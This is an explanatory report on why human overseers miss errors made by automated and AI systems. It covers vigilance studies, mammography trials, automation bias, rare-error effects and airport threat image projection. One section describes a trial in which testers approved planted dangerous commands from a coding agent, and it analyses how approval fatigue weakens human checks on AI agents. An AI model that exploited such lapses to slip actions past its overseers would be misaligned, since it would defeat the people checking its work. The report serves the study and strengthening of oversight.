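Overload theory holds that monitoring uses up mental resources faster than people can replenish them, so the manager needs rest. According to underload theory, the task is so monotonous that her attention moves to something more interesting. In motivational theories, the decline is closer to a choice, because she stops trying once the result no longer seems worth the effort.

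The criterion becomes stricter because observers often begin by overestimating how common signals are, and respond less as they learn that signals are rare. In 1978 the psychologist Angus Craig reanalysed 30 published studies and found strong support for this explanation. If the hiring tool is right 99% of the time, a new manager may reject too many scores in her first hour and fewer in her second. Her catch rate falls, but she may be making better decisions, and a break won't change what she has learned about the tool.

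The evidence doesn't show which explanation of the decline is correct. Mackworth's telephone call could have helped by giving observers a rest or something to think about. Klein and Feltmate conclude that each explanation has some truth and that several will often operate at once. An employer therefore can't infer the right remedy from the decline alone.

### A million mammograms

Breast screening in England provides a much larger test of whether this applies to skilled work. Two specialists separately read each woman's mammograms, usually in the same order, so if their attention fades towards the end of a batch, it fades on the same women. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested a simple remedy in which one specialist started from the other end of the batch, so that the two would be least attentive on different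 women.

Software randomly assigned about 37,700 batches from 46 screening centres, covering nearly 1.2 million women, to be read in the same order or opposite orders. The specialists detected cancer in 0.88% of the women when they read in opposite orders and 0.87% when they read in the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. This excludes the increase of 0.05 points, or one extra cancer for every 2,000 women, that the researchers had aimed to detect according to the trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (2014).

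Reversing the order can help only if performance declines over a batch, so the researchers also tested for a decline directly. The odds that a specialist detected a cancer were almost the same for the fortieth woman in a batch as for the first. But the share of women whom a specialist wanted to recall for further tests fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. A recall resembles an override, since most recalled women turn out to be healthy. A manager who watched only the recall rate would have seen it drop by more than a quarter and might have wrongly concluded that the specialists were missing cancers.

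A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, perhaps too short for a decline to show, and the trial's researchers didn't yet know which cancers the specialists had missed. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) addressed both problems in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* by joining consecutive batches into sessions of up to 200 women without a 20-minute break and adding cancers that caused symptoms within three years.

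They again found no significant decline in detection, even though reviewing got faster. By the 200th woman, the average time per woman had fallen from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women recalled for further tests had fallen from 4.66% to 3.24%.

The study found no significant decline, but its results are consistent with a modest one. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer are multiplied by 0.998 for every five extra women, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 women, this compounds to odds about 8% lower, with an interval from 21% lower to 3% higher. This is good evidence against a collapse like those in the clock test, but weaker evidence that the last women in a long session get as good a check as the first.

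Other studies of people at work point in both directions, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues could find only four before their own.

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Wartime radar | Detection fell after 30 minutes for submarines and 45 minutes for aircraft |
| Air traffic radar, 16 operators | No decline in detecting simulated events mixed into live traffic |
| Airport baggage X-rays | Staff who worked for up to an hour and chose their own breaks caught as many simulated threats as staff who worked for 20 minutes |
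| Norwegian breast screening, 148 radiologists | Over the first 100 cases, cancers detected fell by 5% and false alarms by 19% |

The Norwegian radiologists detected 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 women over those 100 cases, but they raised 10 fewer false alarms per 1,000. For each additional cancer they missed, they spared about 50 healthy women further tests. That looks more like a stricter criterion than a loss of skill, although the radiologists may also have left their hardest cases for later.

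Laboratory studies of medical images had led researchers to expect worse results. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed six of these studies, and the 2024 paper cites it as evidence of a decline. But people in a laboratory know that no patient will suffer if they miss something. The screening specialists were also experienced, worked at their own pace and could choose when to stop. And a mammogram stays on the screen until the specialist has finished with it, whereas a double step of Mackworth's pointer lasted only a moment.

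Like the specialists' cases, an application doesn't vanish if the hiring manager looks away. Someone who watches a fleet of autonomous vehicles is closer to the radar operators. But the hiring manager lacks other things that may protect the specialists. They read at least 5,000 cases a year, they audit their performance against their colleagues', and nobody gives them a score to agree with before they look.

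*The Sustained Attention Paradox* argues that attention declines rapidly regardless of expertise or motivation, even among soldiers and experienced meditators. The mammogram results are evidence against this as a general rule, but they don't show that expertise protected the specialists, because no novices took part.

### Approving the same thing again and again

Habituation may be a greater risk than long hours for people who oversee AI agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the effort they put into detailed comments fell by 22%. Approval rates for code written by people fell over the same period in the same projects.

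That contrast makes general tiredness an unlikely explanation, because a tired reviewer should also approve her colleagues' code with less scrutiny. The rise also tracked each reviewer's experience rather than the date, which is evidence against the agents simply having improved. But the study has no record of which code was wrong, so it can't show that reviewers missed more errors. Some reviewers may have learned to give the agents clearer instructions and so received better code. The reviewers' workload also seems to have grown, which could have reduced their effort even without habituation.

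Anthropic has reported similar behaviour among users of Claude Code, its coding agent. The agent can ask the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that repeatedly approving these prompts leads people to stop paying close attention to what they approve, which it calls "approval fatigue". By August 2026, users were approving 97% of the prompts.

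Most commands are harmless, so even a careful user would approve most of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. They may do so mainly because a plan, though safe, isn't what they wanted, but the gap between the rejection rates for plans and commands suggests that they give plans more thought.

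### The Claude Code trial

To find out what users miss, Anthropic ran what was in effect a planted-error test. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, and they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

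Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%, 95% confidence interval about 12% to 16%) blocked the command. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic tested auto mode, an automated check that can replace the prompts, on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). Its rate was the same early and late in sessions, which suggests that the late commands weren't simply harder to recognise.

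The trial had several strengths. It was large, and the planted command appeared among ordinary prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so errors stayed rare and testers couldn't learn to expect more.

The artificial setting could have biased the result either way. A tester has little to lose if a command wipes a test environment, so she may care less than a developer whose own work is at stake. But she also knows that someone is assessing her, which might make her more careful. The testers' background matters too. Anthropic calls them professional testers, but *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a chart caption that calls them developers. A tester who doesn't write commands for a living might not recognise a dangerous one.

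Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because a poor result for human reviewers supported its decision to make auto mode the default on several of its plans. It announced that decision in the same article that reported the trial. The article doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how clear the danger was. An independent repeat would therefore be useful, though only a very large bias could have turned a good catch rate into 13.6%.

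The decline from 17% to 5% is much less certain than the overall figure. Each tester faced one dangerous command, so the trial compared people tested early in their sessions with different people tested late in theirs. The two groups should be alike if the vendor timed the swap at random and testers reached 50 prompts regardless of how carefully they worked. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing was random.

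If the early and late figures don't come from the same testers, the decline could appear without anyone getting tired. Suppose half the testers read their prompts and block 29% of dangerous commands, while the other half click quickly and block 5%. Early in the sessions, both groups are present and together block 17%. If only the fast clickers get through 50 prompts before the session ends, the late figure is 5%, even though no tester's behaviour has changed.

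Even with random timing, the trial couldn't distinguish the effect of habituation from that of time on task, because testers who had answered 50 prompts had also been working for longer. The vendor could have separated the two by giving some testers many prompts in a short session and others few prompts in a long one.

### The missing false alarm rate

Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether the testers became worse at recognising danger or just more willing to approve commands.

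Ordinary users reject 3% of prompts. If testers early in a session wrongly rejected harmless commands at the same rate and blocked 17% of dangerous ones, their d′ was −0.95 + 1.88, or about 0.93. How their d′ changed later depends on how often they wrongly rejected harmless commands by then, which nobody has published.

| | Dangerous commands blocked | Harmless commands rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
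| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| Late, if testers were less able to tell | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| Late, if testers had stopped reading 70% of prompts | 5% | 0.9% | 0.73 | 2.01 |
| Late, if testers were only readier to approve | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.11 |

If the false alarm rate stayed at 3%, testers had lost most of their ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. If it fell to about 0.5%, testers could still tell the two apart as well as before and had only become more willing to approve commands. The third case, where they read some prompts properly and clicked through the rest, falls in between.

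The 3% is a stand-in for the false alarm rate. It comes from people working on their own projects, and it includes rejections of commands that were dangerous or that the user didn't want. It also varies. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93% approval, which would make the rejection rate 7%. At 7%, the early d′ drops to 0.52, and the late d′ would be −0.17 if the false alarm rate stayed constant. A negative d′ would mean that testers rejected harmless commands more often than dangerous ones. That is hard to believe, so if the false alarm rate started at 7%, it almost certainly fell during the session.

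The real figure would be easy to obtain. About 430 harmless prompts from early in the sessions and 430 from late in them would give an 80% chance of telling 3% from 0.5%, though somewhat more prompts would be needed because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. With over a thousand testers, even one harmless prompt from each would be enough.

The answer would affect what an employer should do. If overseers lose the ability to recognise danger as a session goes on, they need rest or prompts that are easier to understand. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between tasks and dividing long-running work into shifts. If overseers can still recognise danger but approve by reflex, a rested person may start doing so again within minutes. The employer would then do better to stop asking for approval of harmless commands, so that the remaining prompts are worth reading.

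Feedback might help in either case. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* (Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues, 2019) cites studies in which people who were told about their hits and false alarms sustained their attention better, and in some of these the benefit lasted after the feedback stopped. General warnings look less promising. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents and found that 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, but they were no more careful than the others about approving actions. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look.

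Fatigue can explain only a small part of what the testers missed. They approved 910 dangerous commands. If all of them had done as well as those who saw the command early in a session, they would still have approved about 874. The difference is about 36 misses, or 4% of the total, and it covers the whole decline during a session, whatever caused it.

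## Why do rested overseers still miss AI errors?

About 83% of the testers who saw Anthropic's dangerous command early in a session approved it, though few of them can have been tired by then. Rested people miss errors for other reasons. They may trust the system too much, or meet errors so rarely that they stop expecting them. They may lack the knowledge or information to recognise an error, or recognise it but find that objecting brings them no benefit. An employer couldn't tell from a workload or vigilance score which of these was happening, and the score might not show that anything was wrong.

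### How automation bias works

Automation bias can change how much an overseer checks and how she interprets what she finds. A hiring manager who has learned that an AI screening tool is usually right may open fewer applications, or she may open every one but let the tool's score influence how she reads it. She might treat a two-year gap in a CV as a warning if the score is red but ignore the same gap if the score is green.

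Gouraud and colleagues describe an early experiment in which Raja Parasuraman's group demonstrated reduced checking. In a flight simulation, people who monitored the engines themselves detected more than 70% of the problems. When an automated system did the monitoring and people had to catch its failures, they caught far fewer if they also had to steer and manage the fuel, but did not get worse if watching the automation was their only job.

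A busy person who leaves the engines to the automation may report a lighter workload while catching fewer failures, like the manager who clicks through the red scores. But skipped checks can also show up in where people look. Gouraud and colleagues cite studies in which people looked at the raw information less often when they had automation to interpret it.

A change in judgement is harder to observe. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 pilot study in which ten people read mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The tool missed the cancer in 14 of the 60 cases. In those cases, readers typically found 71% of the cancers alone but only 39% with the tool.

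The readers looked nearly as much in these cases as they did without the AI. Eye-tracking cameras recorded 0.44 fixations a second, compared with 0.47 without the AI, and each fixation was about 4% shorter. The share of cancers found, however, fell by nearly half. Most of that loss therefore seems to have come from how the readers judged what they saw, unless the few missing fixations were the ones that would have landed on the cancers.

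Simple obedience doesn't explain all of the results, however. If the readers had just followed the AI, they should have recalled more of the healthy women it wrongly marked. Instead, they correctly cleared 39% of those cases with the AI and only 21% without it. The readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone, or the low suspicion scores that the tool displayed beside some of its marks may have reassured them. The pilot had only ten readers and always used the AI in the second round, so its results can't establish what caused the difference.

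The best-known study of automation bias in this field is older. For *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

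| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These large gaps overstate the harm the wrong suggestions did, because the right suggestions presumably helped. The radiologists would probably have scored below 80% on their own. The 2026 pilot is smaller but has a better comparison, because it also measured the same readers without the AI.

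Automation bias also leaves many errors unexplained. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) studied 40 clinicians who looked for a torn knee ligament on scans. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors these clinicians made with AI assistance. If that is right, eliminating automation bias would still have left more than half of those errors.

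Showing overseers the reasons for an AI's output may do little to help them catch its errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed patients who had breathing failure, with help from a deliberately biased AI. The clinicians were right 61.7% of the time with the biased AI and 63.9% of the time when it also displayed an explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

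### The heart-sound trial

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether physicians would notice an AI system getting worse. In their randomised trial, published in November 2026, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Neely (2026) summarises the results in *A human in the loop is not a control*.

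The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% at the start to about 58% in the last block. Even at the start, they did worse than if they had accepted every answer from the AI, which was right 90% of the time, so their overrides did more harm than good.

In the last block the AI was always wrong. A physician could be right only by disagreeing with it, so the physicians must have overridden it in at least 58% of cases. They weren't accepting its answers blindly, but they were far from reliable at catching its errors. This block was also harder than the earlier ones because the researchers had deliberately mismatched the sounds and the accompanying images. Some physicians may have known that something was wrong without knowing whether to believe the sound or the image.

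Only 6 of the 48 physicians (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the system had deteriorated, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked them directly. Many of the others had apparently disagreed with the AI repeatedly without concluding that it had become less reliable.

Counting overrides might have revealed what the physicians missed. When the AI was right 90% of the time, the physicians were right 81% of the time, so they can have overridden it in at most about 29% of cases. In the last block they overrode it in at least 58%, so their override rate at least doubled. A sudden jump like this can be a sign that the AI has changed. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that organisations monitor patterns across thousands of decisions, which no single reviewer can see.

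The trial also tested a popular remedy called cognitive forcing, in which overseers must commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. It did not improve performance. In the last block, physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer straight away. The groups had only 48 physicians in total, so chance could explain part of the 13-point gap.

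This is puzzling if automation bias means people never form a view of their own. One explanation is that the physicians formed a view and then gave it up when the AI disagreed. Another is that they lacked skill, so their first answers were often wrong. Comparing each physician's first and final answers would help distinguish between these explanations. For the same reason, an employer that makes its hiring managers score applicants before they see the tool's scores should keep both sets of scores.

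The trial has other limits. It took place in a laboratory and covered one diagnostic skill, and 38% of the physicians were still in training. Because the AI got worse as the session went on, tiredness may have contributed to the drop in accuracy. The AI also failed more abruptly than most systems do in practice, but this makes the physicians' failure to notice more worrying, since a gradual decline would presumably be harder to spot.

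### When errors are rare

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search pictures for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Researchers call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

Unlike the vigilance decrement, the low-prevalence effect doesn't depend on a long session or on signals that vanish. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they can look at each picture for as long as they like. They become less willing to call something doubtful a target, and they give up the search sooner. After 99 correct scores in a row, the hiring manager may treat an odd answer in the next application as a quirk of the applicant rather than a sign that the tool has misread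 the application. Or she may close the file before she reaches the odd answer.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal caseload of 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the cases the radiologists read had cancer. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 added cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer. The last two columns below apply the usual formulas to the published rates.

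| Setting | Cancers missed | Healthy women flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Laboratory, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |

The radiologists clearly wanted more evidence in the hospital before they flagged a case. They also seem to have been worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue there, although the difference in false alarms wasn't statistically significant, so the d′ values are rough. The 15 cancers that the radiologists missed in the hospital were visible enough to find. All six laboratory readers found seven of them, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

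The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful. The radiologists also read the laboratory cases in a single sitting of about three hours. An employer who relied on a fatigue measure would have wrongly expected the worse result in the laboratory.

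The low-prevalence effect suggests that a more reliable AI system can be harder to oversee, because each improvement gives the overseer less reason to expect an error. Gouraud and colleagues note that people who work with systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of failure. None of the search experiments varied how often an AI system was wrong, so applying their results to AI errors is an inference. The inference is reasonable because *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence of the effect in airport screeners and drivers as well as radiologists.

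A tool whose errors are harder to catch can still be safer if it makes fewer of them. Suppose the hiring tool scores 10,000 applicants and the manager misses errors at the rates that Wolfe found. If the tool gets half of its scores wrong, it makes 5,000 errors and she misses 350. If it gets 1% wrong, it makes 100 errors and she misses 30. Her catch rate is lower with the more accurate tool, at 70% rather than 93%, but 320 fewer applicants are left with wrong scores. Comparing the two tools by catch rate alone would therefore favor the worse one.

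A smaller improvement in the tool could still be offset by a drop in the manager's catch rate. If the developer halves the tool's error rate from 2% to 1% but she catches 60% of errors instead of 80%, she still misses 40 errors in every 10,000 scores. The danger is greater if the employer has removed other checks because the tool has improved.

The obvious remedies have a poor record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group to reduce the effect. People didn't find a larger share of rare targets when they were forced to respond more slowly or when they searched in pairs. This is discouraging for employers who hope to solve the problem with a minimum review time or a second reviewer. People found more of the rare targets only when they were given short bursts of searches in which targets were common, with feedback on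 each answer, and this also led to more false alarms.

### Errors the overseer cannot recognise

Some errors would escape the manager even if she were fully alert and expecting them. Gaube and colleagues argue that catching errors depends on how easy they are to detect, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether she has an intervention that works.

Gouraud and colleagues describe a hard-to-detect error that led an airliner to crash at Mont Sainte-Odile in France. During the landing procedure, the pilots selected the wrong units for their descent, and the aircraft came down far more steeply than they expected. The units appeared on the selection button but not on the display. Measuring the pilots' alertness would not have revealed this flaw in the cockpit.

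A lack of knowledge has the same effect on the catch rate but needs a different remedy. Suppose the hiring tool marks down an applicant because it doesn't recognise her foreign nursing diploma. The employer has to change the dashboard if it leaves out the diploma. But if the manager can see the diploma and doesn't recognise it either, the manager needs training or a colleague who knows the subject.

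An overseer who doubts her own knowledge may also defer to a system that seems more expert. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), warns that this is likely when the system works on complex or specialised data. The mammography results fit that account, since the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. But even they erred in more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions, so expertise is only a partial defence.

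### Does using AI wear away skill?

An overseer may have had the necessary knowledge but lost it because the AI now does the work. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI tools highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. An August 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compared doctors' unassisted colonoscopies from before and after their clinics introduced AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share of these procedures in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

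A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the fall. In *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned that other factors might have influenced the findings. For example, the later patients might have had fewer growths to find, or the doctors might have been busier.

A newer trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

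| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither group did significantly better or worse after losing it than before getting it. For all 13 doctors together, the odds of finding a polyp were 5% lower afterwards than before, with a 95% confidence interval from 18% lower to 11% higher. The drop in the 2025 study is equivalent to about 27% lower odds, well outside that range.

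This is fairly good evidence against a rapid, general loss of skill, but it doesn't rule out a slow one. Most of the doctors performed only about 70 to 310 colonoscopies with the AI, and three of the inexperienced ones did 25 or fewer after losing access to it. Also, one study counted all polyps, while the other counted only precancerous ones. An editorial on another study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also calls that study's findings a "reassuring signal".

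Both colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors worked without the AI. But an overseer's job is to catch what the AI misses while it is running, and a doctor could keep her skill and still stop looking outside the areas the AI highlights. Loss of skill and automation bias are therefore separate risks for the hiring manager. A good score on applications the tool hasn't processed would reassure us only about loss of skill.

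### When objecting does not pay

A hiring manager who spots a wrong score still has to decide whether to object. EDPS notes that overseers may let an output stand because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. If she promotes a red-rated applicant who does badly, her superiors will hear about it, but nobody will know if she lets the tool reject a strong one.

Signal detection theory gives a sense of how much expected blame could matter. Suppose an overseer has a d′ of 2.49, the AI tool gets 1% of its scores wrong, and she sets her criterion for flagging a score to minimize the blame she expects. If she expects equal blame for a false alarm and a miss, she will catch about 27% of the errors. If she expects ten times as much blame for a false alarm, she will catch about 6%. Her ability and the effort of reading the files are the same in both cases.

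Researchers have more evidence on how people respond to biased recommendations than on how blame affects people. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

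The researchers first recruited several hundred people as applicants, whose tasks resembled either work (adding up numbers for five minutes) or borrowing (deciding how much of a loan to pay back). Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Some professionals decided alone, while others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

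The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. Without AI, they slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. Under Article 14, overseers should remain aware of automation bias, but in this study a direct warning about the system's bias did not protect the applicants.

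The professionals chose the applicant the AI preferred only about 55% of the time even when the gap in grades was wide, although following either AI would have earned most of them more money. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. They also found that people overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences. An employer would have seen a very high override rate, but the overrides gave no protection against discrimination.

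Other people have followed biased advice much more closely. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports on an American study in which 528 people chose among equally qualified men for 16 kinds of job. Without AI, they chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the AI moderately favoured one group, they did too, and when it was severely biased, their choices were only slightly less biased. The equal qualifications may explain some of the contrast, because they gave participants little reason to disagree with the AI. An overseer can thus fail by accepting too much or by overriding for the wrong reasons, and she need not be tired to do either. The professionals in the European experiment, for example, made only 12 choices.

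The European experiment didn't vary what the professionals stood to gain or lose, so it can't show how much incentives matter. The evidence on incentives comes from later interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers. They saw themselves as representing their employer, put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. This shows that some overseers think this way, but the sample is too small to estimate how common it is.

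Laboratory searches provide some support. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward than the others. When reward favored one target and frequency another, frequency had the stronger effect. Rewarding the manager for catching errors might therefore help, but it probably wouldn't cancel out the effect of seeing so few of them.

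### A separate test for each cause

The employer can tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the manager catches more errors, as with the causes of a bad afternoon.

| Possible cause | What to do | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Have some managers judge applicants with the tool's wrong score on screen, and others judge the same applicants without it | Judgements are more accurate without the score |
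| Rare errors | Plant equally difficult errors in 1 of 200 cases in some weeks and 1 of 10 in others | She catches a larger share when errors are common |
| Missing information | Tell her that a case contains an error, and let her search first on the normal screen and then with all the documents | She finds the error only with the documents |
| Missing knowledge | Give her the same case, all the documents and unlimited time | A specialist finds the error and she doesn't |
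| Loss of skill | Have her judge cases without the tool before its introduction and again every few months | Her accuracy falls, while that of colleagues who don't use the tool holds steady |
| Incentives | Ask for a confidential opinion alongside her official decision | She privately identifies errors that she officially accepts |

A few cases can be enough to test for missing information or missing knowledge. If the manager knows that each of ten files contains an error and still finds none, she almost certainly can't recognise errors of that kind. Someone who could find a quarter of such errors would miss all ten only about 6% of the time. The tests for automation bias and rare errors compare two catch rates, so they need dozens of planted errors in each condition.

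To test whether better conditions would help the manager catch the errors she missed, the employer should show her half of them again exactly as before and the other half under better conditions, then compare how many she catches in each half. This comparison matters because people miss some errors by chance. If she catches 80% of errors of a certain difficulty and her misses are random, she will catch about 80% of the missed ones on a second look even if nothing has changed.

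## How do other safety-critical fields test their human monitors?

Airports have tested their security staff with fictional threats for at least 20 years, so an employer who wants to test a hiring manager can build on an existing method. Three other regulated fields also rely on people to watch for rare failures, though each tests something different.

| Field | What testers measure | After a bad result |
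|---|---|---|
| Airport screening | The share of fictional threats that each screener catches | Extra training for the screener |
| Driving | Whether a detector notices that a driver is sleepy | A warning to the driver |
| Nuclear control rooms | Whether crews can handle simulated failures | Changes to the control room |
| Air traffic control | Expected workload and hours on duty | Less traffic or a different roster |

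### Airport screening

An airport screener searches X-ray images of baggage for prohibited items. With threat image projection (TIP), the X-ray machine occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag. If the screener suspects a threat, she presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, she examines the X-ray image again without it, since the bag could also contain a real threat. A message also appears if she misses a fictional threat.

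*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (European Commission, 2015) sets the EU's rules for threat image projection (TIP). In the text of January 2020, screeners must get no warning of a fictional threat, and the threats must not always appear in the same place. Each screener logs in under an individual identifier, and the system stores the results for at least 12 months. Some systems show complete images of bags that aren't there, and these need a library large enough that a screener shouldn't see the same image twice in 12 months. An amendment of February 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (European Commission, 2026), did not change the TIP rules. In the UK, some image libraries now need official approval, and operators must change 10% of the images to renew that approval, according to *Threat image projection*, a page by the CAA, the UK's aviation regulator.

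The published TIP rules contain no minimum catch rate. But Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that the EU requires extra training for screeners whose catch rate falls below a threshold. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their results.

Those consequences are fair only if the catch rate reflects a screener's ability rather than luck in getting easy images. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They split the results into halves and checked whether screeners who did well in one half also did well in the other. With about 100 images per screener, the reliability of the catch rate was 0.7, meaning that real differences between screeners accounted for 70% of the variation in their scores and chance for the rest.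 This held only when the average catch rate was below 90%, because scores hardly differ when most screeners catch almost every threat.

A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first impression, but Buser and colleagues cite advice to reach at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a result has consequences for an individual. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability grows with the length of a test:

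new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the original reliability and k is how many times longer the new test is. If a 100-image test has a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 images and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. The screeners saw an average of roughly 410 fictional threats a year, so reaching 0.9 would take nearly a year.

The machines added a threat to 2.9% of bags. At that rate, the hiring manager would see about 12 planted errors among her 400 daily applications and would reach 390 planted errors in 34 working days. But if the tool makes only four real errors a day, she would see about three times as many planted errors as real ones. Airports accept this partly because frequent threats are meant to counter the low-prevalence effect. They also plant threats continuously, so they measure the catch rate under the screener's normal working conditions. An employer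 who planted errors for one month and then stopped couldn't assume that the catch rate stayed the same the next month.

Buser and colleagues compared screeners' TIP results with their performance in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with better TIP results also did better in the covert tests. The study covered nearly 1,200 covert tests of 474 screeners, or about 2.5 each, which is far too few to judge anyone individually. TIP is useful because it supplies hundreds of results per person, and those results give some indication of how well that person catches real threats.

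Earlier evidence was weaker. Buser and colleagues cite a 2017 study that found a correlation of 0.31 between TIP and covert tests in one dataset and none in another. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) found that TIP results were reliable for checked baggage but not for cabin baggage, where reliability was at most 0.58. Schwaninger, who worked on both studies, has a professional interest in TIP. He chaired the research centre CASRA when its newsletter (CASRA, 2018) presented the centre's tool for analysing TIP data. An independent repeat at another airport would make the 2025 result more convincing.

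Fictional threats can also look fake. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) asked 83 screeners to search images that included 600 from a real TIP system. In about one of every six TIP images, the threat was oddly aligned with the objects around it, such as a bomb lying askew in a tray where everything else was straight. Screeners caught these threats more easily. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that the fake-looking images lowered the airport's measured miss rate only slightly, from 12.8% to 11.7%.

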